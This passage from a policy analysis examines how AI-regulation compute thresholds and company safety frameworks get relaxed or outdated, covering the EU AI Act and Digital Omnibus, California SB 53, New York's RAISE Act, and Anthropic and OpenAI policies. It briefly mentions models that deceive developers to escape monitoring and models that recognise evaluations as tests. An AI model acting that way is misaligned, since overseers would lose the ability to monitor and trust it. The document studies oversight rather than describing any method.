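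The Commission can also change which models meet the threshold without changing the number. Under the Act's preamble, the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data counts towards the total, and the Commission's guidelines specify how to count it. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 0.4 × 10^25 to generate training data. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. If new guidelines counted only a quarter of the data generation, the total would fall to 0.9 × 10^25, below the threshold. Parliament and the Council cannot veto guidelines, though a court could reject an interpretation that contradicted the Act.

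### The pressure to raise the figure

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, by July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

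By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The law that amended the AI Act in July 2026 left Article 51 unchanged.

There is a reasonable case for a higher threshold. The drafters of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice write on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Rules designed for a few leading laboratories may be excessive for a company several years behind them. But a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, because by Kaplan's account the company trained them with fewer operations. Keeping the present threshold and letting individual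 providers rebut the presumption would be less likely to miss such models, but it would give the regulator more work.

France and Germany would also need only a few allies to prevent the Council from vetoing a change. For the Council to object, governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population must agree, and the two countries have about a third of that population. If the Commission gave them the increase they asked for, Parliament would be more likely than the Council to stop it.

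Article 51 sets no review schedule, so the Commission could start a review just when a favoured company's model is approaching the threshold. Regular reviews would make the timing of a change less suspicious. In a study for the Commission's research centre, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose fixed review periods for computing thresholds, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

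### The Digital Omnibus

The largest relaxation so far is the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as an ordinary law amending the AI Act, not as a delegated act. The ban in Articles 6 and 7 on lowering protection applies only when the Commission uses its delegated powers, so Parliament and the Council can rewrite the Act, including those articles, by ordinary legislation.

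Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The table shows the main changes and the reasons given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026).

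| Change | Effect | Legislators' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 | Relaxation | Technical standards and national authorities were late |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 | Relaxation | The same |
| Narrower definition of a "safety component" | Relaxation | The old wording risked including harmless systems |
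| Machinery moves to its own safety law | Depends on rules due by August 2028 | To avoid overlapping requirements |
| Companies must support staff knowledge of AI, no longer ensure it | Relaxation | Burden, especially on smaller companies |
| Ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Tightening | The spread of "nudification" applications |

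The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, text before signature) relaxes the rules by narrowing the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one. The legislators limited this relaxation by adding that a system does count if its failure would endanger health or safety.

The delay will also have some permanent effects. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. If a company first sells a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original date, the program would have had to meet them from the start. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't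 change. Many companies update their software often enough to lose this exemption, but they now have a reason to keep each update small.

### Reasons and objections

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission blamed the postponement on slow implementation by member states and on companies' need for time to adapt. New information of this kind can justify a relaxation. Harmonised standards translate broad legal duties into technical steps, and without them a small company may not know how much testing is enough. Businesses welcomed the agreement on new dates, and ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* reported that the agreement could remove "genuine friction".

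But the institutions that relaxed the rules were partly responsible for the lateness. Some governments had been slow to set up their authorities, and governments then voted in the Council on the delay. The Commission was due to give companies guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2026, and its memorandum on the Omnibus describes them as still in preparation. An American court refused to let the Energy Department rely on an emergency of its own making, but that argument was not available here because the legislature itself changed the dates.

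Late standards also can't explain the whole package, because the same law changed the rules on staff training and the definition of a safety component, which have little to do with standards. Legislators were under pressure to accept the package quickly, since rejecting it would have brought the high-risk duties into force in August, before the standards were ready.

Consumer advocates had wider objections. One critic told Euronews that the proposal "can only be read as deregulation". *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites reports that the proposal mostly answered the demands of large technology companies. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but complained that the Omnibus failed to raise the "outdated compute threshold".

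The Commission's proposal would have left the new dates partly to the Commission, with margins of six months for listed uses and twelve for products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. Parliament and the Council removed this weakness through ordinary legislation by writing fixed dates into the law, so a further delay would need another law.

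The Omnibus lets the Commission limit some high-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, but only if those laws protect people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. For their own changes, the legislators stated in the preamble that they were not reducing protection, but nobody has to prove this before the changes apply.

### Changes to companies' own frameworks

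The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, addresses the thresholds companies set for themselves. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also outline the safeguards for each tier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not outline safeguards for Critical models when Astra approached the Critical threshold.

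Signatories may change their frameworks, but each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. They must give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. They must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it.

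This addresses Zhu's finding that companies' public accounts of their revisions often did not clearly identify weakened commitments. A regulator with both versions can compare them and ask about an omission. The public gets less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code also requires a company to describe how it changes its framework, but lets the company choose the procedure. The chief executive could approve a relaxation alone, put it into effect the same day and inform the AI Office the following week. The Code requires no supermajority or waiting period and has no general ban on relaxation.

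The Commission can act on what it learns. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a relaxed framework meant that a company no longer met the Act's own duty to reduce systemic risks, the Commission could enforce that duty.

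The Code remains voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but the Omnibus removed that power. Legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and so do not need formal approval.

The Code's safety chapter also depends on the 10^25 threshold, because it covers only providers of models with systemic risk. If the Commission raised the figure through a single delegated act, a company whose models all left the category would no longer have systemic-risk duties under the Act. It would also no longer have to tell the AI Office under the Code when it changes its framework, even if the change relaxes the company's own rules.

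## American AI laws: a computing threshold fixed in statute

The first American threshold for general-purpose AI models lasted less than fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They also had to report the model's safety test results and how they protected its weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

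Biden had set a threshold that no model on the market had reached, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The first model to pass it, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI, came out the month after the revocation. Biden had created the threshold by signing an order, so the next president could remove it the same way, without new evidence, advance notice or a vote.

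California, New York and Illinois have since written 10^26 into statutes. A statute is much harder to repeal than an executive order, but also harder to update.

### California's fixed definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

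Only the legislature can change these figures, although earlier proposals would have let officials do so. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its definition every year by regulation, with a board's approval. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the bill's backers removed this power to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

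In place of the attorney general's power, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. The legislature can ignore the advice. The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, but raising or lowering the figure would take only 21 of its 40 members, a majority of the Assembly and the governor's signature.

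The first report is due by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department would review only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. Anthropic began proposing a threshold of 10^25 in June, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed its training compute in December. The department can still consider all three events because it has to assess recent evidence, but the public had no chance to comment on them.

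The law also tells the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Training compute is a simple measure and can be estimated before training begins, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because laboratories usually keep their figures secret. 凤凰网 reported McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Anyone relying on these estimates would probably have thought that SB 53 covered more of Anthropic's models than it did.

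### A duty to explain, but no ban on weakening

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but does not forbid weakening the framework. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The same rule applies whether the change relaxes or tightens the framework, and the law sets no standard for the justification. An invented justification could be illegal, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a merely weak one would not be.

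Suppose the invented laboratory from the first section were in California. It could legally have its board vote on 1 March to replace "twice" with "three times", release the model on 2 March, and publish the new framework on 31 March. The only earlier clue would be the summary of risk assessments and their results, which the developer has to publish by the day of release. From this summary, a reader who remembered the old threshold could see that the new model's ratio of 2.4 was above it.

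If the laboratory releases the model without first changing its framework, it could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each week of delay costs it $50 million in sales, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals the sales lost in about three and a half hours. The embarrassment of a lawsuit might well do more damage. Amending the framework first avoids both, so the law gives a company a reason to relax a commitment rather than break it. The law may also discourage precise commitments, since vague ones are harder to violate.

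Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so outsiders have no equivalent of the lawsuit that stopped the Energy Department from lowering the air-conditioner standard. The law does protect employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report violations to the attorney general, which makes it harder for a company to hide a relaxation from the state.

A company may also keep the document it writes for regulators separate from its better-known policy. If OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework, the company could relax its Preparedness Framework without having to explain the change to California.

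GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. The state can therefore check whether a company followed its own threshold rules, but has no standard for deciding whether those rules were strict enough.

In November 2026, California's government proposed to change this. Under the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design successor systems. A company could still relax its own framework, but not below the state baseline. Newsom leaves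 office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to adopt the proposals.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Some of its rules were stricter than California's. The act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

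Amendments in March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53. The Center for Data Innovation reports that they ended the coverage of distilled models and dropped the requirement that training compute cost at least $100 million. Dropping the cost requirement tightened the act slightly, because it now covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations even if the compute cost less than $100 million.

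The change on distillation is probably the more important one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses 10^25 to train a smaller one on its outputs. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability. Under California's wording, which New York adopted, the total includes modifications to "a preceding foundation model" but does not clearly include the compute used to train a separate teacher model, so the small model probably falls below the threshold.

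Like SB 53, New York's amended act requires a large developer to publish and justify material changes to its framework, but does not forbid changes that weaken it. The act relies on this disclosure instead of the original ban on dangerous deployments. Its computing threshold is also written into the statute, so only the legislature can change it.

Illinois uses the same threshold in its SB 315. Matching rules are convenient for developers, but any correction to the threshold now has to pass three legislatures separately. If California lowers its threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations will be a frontier model there but not in New York or Illinois until those states lower theirs too.

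### How fast the threshold drifts

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given amount of training compute, improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after *t* years a developer can match a model that once took 10^26 operations with only

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}$$

operations. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement falls to 10^25 after about 15 months.

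Newsom signed SB 53 a little over 14 months before Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026. By this estimate, a developer could by then reach the capability the law had treated as the frontier with roughly 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the law's, but in terms of capability it would do little more than restore the protection California adopted in 2025. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the legislature would need to lower the threshold again a year later, to about 1.7 × 10^24, to keep the same level of protection.

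The sixfold rate is uncertain, and other estimates range from threefold to 60-fold. Small developers may lag behind the average, because laboratories keep many of their best methods secret and some methods may work well only in large training runs.

The rate can change too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measured progress in the models' capabilities did not speed up as much. A legislature that wrote sixfold into a formula would be fixing another number that could go out of date, and it would first have to decide which kind of progress it meant.

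Reinforcement learning also complicates the use of a computing threshold. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to data Kaplan released. SB 53 counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, but it weighs all operations equally, regardless of how much they add to the model's abilities. The law also ignores the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, which can make the model much more capable too.

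### Whether SB 53 still covers Anthropic's models

Anthropic has stated that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore appear to be below the threshold under California's way of counting.

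Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations, which would be consistent with the word "most". Training one model of that size is enough to meet the computing threshold, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. But most of the law's duties apply only to a developer's frontier models, so the company may have to report to the state on one model but not on a slightly smaller one.

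| SB 53 provision | Does it apply to a large frontier developer's model below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Only if the developer chooses to include the model |
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, only encouraged |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No, unless the statement is about compliance with the framework |
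| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Yes |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the late changes to the bill. The legislature could therefore close much of this gap without changing the 10^26 figure, by applying the duties to all of a large frontier developer's capable models. A new company that trained only efficient models would still be exempt, because it would never become a frontier developer.

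The rule on adding up compute brings some models back under the law. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 0.7 × 10^26 operations and uses another 0.2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The total is 0.9 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. If the developer later improves the same model with another 0.2 × 10^26, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and the new version is a frontier model. But if the developer uses better methods to train a new model from scratch, the count starts again at zero, even if the new model is more capable.

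### The Hugging Face break-in and the definition of an incident

According to 凤凰网, McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. A lower threshold alone would probably not have changed that. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft or loss of control of a frontier model only if somebody dies or is injured. It must report other harm if the harm results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

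The break-in did not clearly meet any of these conditions, regardless of how much compute the models had used. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed several categories of incident to cover only those that cause actual harm. This relaxed the bill's consequences without changing the compute threshold.

OpenAI's proposed amendment deals with this problem more directly. Constantin reports that it would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal is narrow, but unlike lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, it would cover the kind of event that had just happened.

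### The case for a movable definition

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that the legal definition of a frontier model should change as models become more capable and cheaper to train, so that it covers dangerous models without burdening harmless ones. It cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute, as they did Anthropic's.

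The findings at the start of California's SB 53 set out two aims that can require different thresholds. The legislature wanted to follow the frontier and avoid burdening smaller companies behind it, but it also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might become dangerous later and need further legislation. As in the EU, the first aim can call for a higher threshold and the second for a lower one. An official with power to change the definition could justify a change in either direction unless it was clear which aim takes priority.

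For now, both aims point towards a lower figure, because the present one misses some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

The think tank wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body in the Commerce Department, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it. Such a definition would track danger more closely than compute does. But developers could no longer tell before training whether the law would apply, and regulators would depend on capability evaluations that models may recognise as tests. Kaplan's alternative to a limit on pretraining loss has a similar drawback. Under that alternative, as Radar Digital describes it, Anthropic would combine independent evaluators inside the laboratories with tests of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and the part AI plays in building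 new systems.

A definition that officials can change is also only as reliable as the body that changes it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to an administration that revoked the previous federal threshold on its first day. It would also consult the companies it covers, which know most about the technology and gain most from a relaxation. SB 53 at least prevents officials from quietly raising the 10^26 threshold, but it also prevents them from lowering it, which is a serious drawback in a field where efficiency improves several times over each year.

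### Small firms and the size test

SB 53's supporters and opponents both worried about burdening small firms, and a lower compute threshold would bring some of those firms under the law. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

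The burden on such a start-up would be light, though. With less than $500 million in revenue, it would not need a safety framework. When it released a model, it would have to publish basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A lower threshold would be a heavier burden on large companies with modest models. For example, a car manufacturer that trained its own assistant would then need a framework for catastrophic risks.

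The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a laboratory could spend $2 billion of investors' money on a very capable model before selling anything and still not count as large. Even after a successful launch, the heavier duties would not apply until the next calendar year. A test based on spending would cover the laboratory sooner.

### The federal bills of 2026

On 23 July 2026, two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress with support from Democrats. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would tie coverage to a developer's spending on AI research and development and set stricter duties for larger developers, including independent audits and incident reports.

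A spending threshold would hold up better than the threshold of 10^26 operations as training becomes more efficient. A leading laboratory usually spends the savings on more research, so it would stay above the spending threshold even if each of its models took less compute. But companies could dispute which expenses count as AI research, and the threshold would not cover a small firm that obtained a dangerous model cheaply, for example by distilling it from a leading one.

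Obernolte's office has also published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which uses California's definition of a frontier model. If Congress put that definition's 10^26 threshold into federal law without letting an agency update it, changing the figure would require another act of Congress, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. A federal figure could remain outdated for even longer than California's. If an agency could update it, protection against gradual relaxation would depend on whether the agency first had to meet conditions like those in Article 7 of the EU AI Act.

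Ripon Advance does not name an official who could update the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold. The bill's sponsors say it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which suggests that they want to displace at least some state law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On 18 November, Newsom was still complaining that the federal government had failed to create any meaningful AI oversight.

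The effect on the states would depend on how Congress worded the law. It could set minimum duties and let California demand more, or it could forbid states to regulate the same risks at all. Under the stricter wording, one federal act could remove the thresholds of all three states, however carefully each state had protected its own. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. (In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself.)

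Unless federal law preempts it, SB 53 provides one useful protection against a weaker federal rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal government later relaxes its standard below that level, the office must withdraw the permission, and the state's rule applies again. This protection does not cover the compute threshold. The Department of Technology's advice on the threshold must align with any definition in federal law as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

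Congress could offer AI developers who want a single national rule an exchange like the one in the 1987 appliance law. States would give up their separate thresholds only if the federal agency were barred from lowering the overall level of protection.

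## How the thresholds were relaxed, and what slowed it

The table compares ten thresholds and similar limits. Nobody has formally relaxed the California and EU computing thresholds, but better training methods have weakened both.

| Case | Who could relax it, and by what vote | Notice | Was relaxing harder than tightening? | Route | What resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's four-fifths clause, 2010 | Parliament, by two thirds of all members | Ordinary bill | No | Formal amendment | Nothing, once one alliance held two thirds of the seats |
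| German debt brake, 2025 | Both chambers, by two thirds | Ordinary bill, passed within a month of an election | No | Formal amendment, partly by adding exceptions | The Greens, who won concessions |
| US bank threshold, 2018–19 | Congress and the president, then the Fed's board, by simple majority | Public bill, then a public rule | No | Formal amendment and more lenient supervision | A minority in each vote |
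| US air-conditioner standard, 2001–04 | Only Congress, though the Energy Department tried alone | No public comment on the first delays | Yes | Redefinition and delay | States and campaigners, through a court |
| Biden's 10^26 reporting order, 2025 | The president alone | None | No | Revocation | Nothing |
| California's 10^26 threshold | The legislature, by majority, with the governor's signature | Public bill | No | Drift | The need for a new law, which also delays corrections |
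| EU 10^25 threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually at least three months | No | Drift | Nothing so far, as the Commission has not tried to raise it |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | Parliament and the Council, by ordinary law | Eight months from proposal to effect | Only for the Commission's own changes | Formal amendment, mainly postponement | Legislators who insisted on fixed dates |
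| Anthropic's policy, 2023–26 | The board, with no supermajority | Since 2026, as late as the day of the change | No | Formal amendment and redefinition | Outside critics, and trustees who could only advise |
| OpenAI's framework, 2023–26 | The chief executive or a designee, unless the board reverses it | None required | No | Formal amendment | Outside critics |

### Does a higher vote slow relaxation?

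Germany and Hungary both required a two-thirds majority to amend their constitutions, but the rule forced a bargain only in Germany. Mussel's explanation in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, a dissertation on amendment rates, fits both cases. It depends on how many veto players the party system and the voting rule produce together. Merz needed votes from a party outside his planned coalition and from several state governments, whereas Orbán needed only his own alliance's votes.

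The vote to postpone the EU's high-risk duties shows how much the method of counting matters. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), 423 members voted for the package, 57 voted against and 174 abstained. Under a rule requiring two thirds of the votes for or against, it would have passed with 88%. Under the Hungarian rule of two thirds of all members, it would have needed 480 votes and failed, because abstentions would have had the same effect as votes against.

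The number of revisions is a poor measure of lost protection. Anthropic needs its board's approval to amend its policy and has replaced it eight times, while OpenAI's chief executive can amend its framework and the company has revised it once. This seems to contradict the claim that stricter approval rules slow relaxation, but OpenAI's single revision contained at least six relaxations.

An easy amendment procedure can also go unused. Tsebelis, in *Changing the Rules*, calls strict provisions a necessary condition for rare and minor amendments, but Spain's constitution is flexible and seldom amended, which suggests that strict provisions are closer to a sufficient condition. OpenAI's long gap between revisions is therefore weak evidence of whether its procedure would stop a relaxation that its leaders wanted.

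On balance, the claim holds where the extra votes belong to people who might refuse. It has little support where one leader controls them.

### Does outside approval do more than a higher vote inside?

The air-conditioner case is the best evidence that an outside body can stop a relaxation. The Energy Department's leaders agreed among themselves, so requiring a higher vote inside the department would not have stopped them, but a court did. The Czech Senate's rejection of the firearms amendment also supports this.

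The bank threshold is strong evidence that requiring outside approval may not prevent relaxation, because an approver can be formally separate from an industry and still want what the industry wants. Raising the threshold required approval from the House, the Senate and the president, all formally separate from the regional banks and the Fed. All three agreed after years of lobbying.

An outside body that must approve changes can also be weakened or abolished. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions with a veto, such as upper houses of parliament, and asked why some countries, such as Denmark and Sweden, abolished them while others, such as Australia and Germany, kept them. They found that governments were more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions unless the same parties consistently controlled both the institution and the government. An outside body that often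 refuses changes may therefore be weakened or abolished as a result, and one that lasts may do so because it rarely disagrees. In Hungary, for example, Fidesz cut the Constitutional Court's powers after the court struck down several laws.

No laboratory has yet tested the claim on amendments, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires an outsider's consent to them. The closest arrangements are advisory. Anthropic's board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Both boards belong to the same corporate group, and the framework does not require either to approve the update.

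The evidence favours requiring outside approval over requiring a larger internal majority, but only if the approver does not share the proposer's interests and the proposer cannot remove the approver.

### Does advance publication change outcomes?

This claim has the weakest support. The German amendment and the American bank bill both passed after open debate, which stopped neither relaxation.

The Digital Omnibus is the best case for publishing proposals before they become law. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* recounts, and the law took effect eight months later. During those months, Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's adjustable dates with fixed ones. But they had the votes to insist on this, and a body that could only read the proposal might have achieved nothing.

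Readers did help change Anthropic's policy once. Five weeks after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold, partly because readers had found the wording ambiguous. The company chose the interpretation that makes the threshold harder to reach, so anyone who had relied on the stricter one no longer could.

Publicity can also influence a company through the people it wants to hire. Amodei writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. It could also discourage a company from relaxing a threshold, if recruits learned of the change before signing a contract.

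The constitutional data don't support the idea that delay alone slows amendment. Ginsburg and Melton, quoted in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, found that countries requiring votes in several parliamentary sessions had higher amendment rates. The effect was not statistically significant, and countries may add a second vote because they expect to amend often, so this probably doesn't mean that delay encourages amendments.

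Notice seems to matter most when somebody can act on it. The Energy Department's failure to seek public comment helped its opponents because a court could enforce the department's duty to seek it. Neither laboratory has to wait a fixed time between announcing a relaxation and applying it, so nobody knows what employees or customers would do with that time.

### Does an anti-backsliding clause hold until a higher body overrides it?

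The appliance clause bound the Energy Department in 2004 but did not bind Congress, which cancelled several new standards in 2025. The EU's clauses likewise restrict the Commission's delegated acts but not ordinary laws, and Parliament and the Council used one to postpone the high-risk duties. Hungary's four-fifths clause was a voting rule rather than a ban, but it had the same weakness and failed because parliament needed only two thirds to delete it.

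The clause held only in part, though, because the department got around it between those two dates by redefining showerheads and light bulbs. The clause protected the numbers much better than it protected the energy savings Congress wanted from them.

It also depended on states and campaigners who could sue. The EU clauses have not faced a comparable test, and Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 safeguards at least as robust gives outsiders no right to enforce it.

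So the claim is right about who can openly defeat such a clause, but one well-documented court victory is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Does change move elsewhere when amendment is hard?

No amendment to the U.S. Constitution was ratified between the Twelfth, in 1804, and the Thirteenth, in 1865. *The Philosophy of Amendment* argues that constitutional change continued in those years, because the states held almost ceaseless conventions to revise their own constitutions while states and the Supreme Court competed to interpret the federal one. Free Black men in northern states also held dozens of their own conventions. The appliance law is a similar case, with disputed definitions and a review that came seven years late.

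Oversight also changes through reinterpretation, staffing and enforcement even when the written rules are easy to amend. Anthropic's board can amend its policy by an ordinary vote, yet the company revised the meaning of its AI research threshold twice within five months of version 3.0. OpenAI reorganised the staff who assessed catastrophic risks, although its chief executive could have amended the framework. Fed supervisors became less assertive while Congress and the Fed's board were relaxing the written rules.

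Redefinition is easy under any amendment rule and attracts less attention than open relaxation. A strict amendment rule prevents open relaxation, so it probably increases the use of redefinition, but these cases are not enough to estimate by how much.

A company may still declare a threshold met after redefining it. In July 2026 Anthropic ruled that AI which only offset a slowdown in research would not count towards its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for its share sale. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

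The two statements are compatible because the July text applies if the company observes *or expects* the acceleration, so a forecast could trigger the threshold before any existing model did. The pause Amodei announced on 30 November therefore came 20 days after a declared crossing, although he describes the company's measures as voluntary. Anthropic still listed the July text as its current version on 2 December, so it had not rewritten the threshold after meeting it. But meeting the threshold no longer requires an unconditional halt, which makes it easier to admit.

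### Where the cases differ in kind

Evidence from states probably exaggerates how well the same procedure would work in an AI company. A parliamentary majority that relaxes a limit on itself can lose the next election, and a later majority can reverse the change, as Tisza did in Hungary. An agency works under a law that someone else wrote. An AI company writes the limit, interprets it and earns the revenue from loosening it, while most of the people at risk have no vote in its decisions.

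OpenAI's two frameworks suggest how much enforcement matters. The company can amend its Preparedness Framework without advance notice or a published justification. For material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, it commits to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the deadline set by California law. Differences in corporate culture cannot easily explain the gap, since the same company wrote both. The Frontier Governance Framework still lets OpenAI publish after making a change, because the law does too.

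Voluntary rules can also look firmer than they are. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending Anthropic's February rewrite, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic's declaration of 10 November, however, appeared in a securities filing, where investors can sue over a misleading statement.

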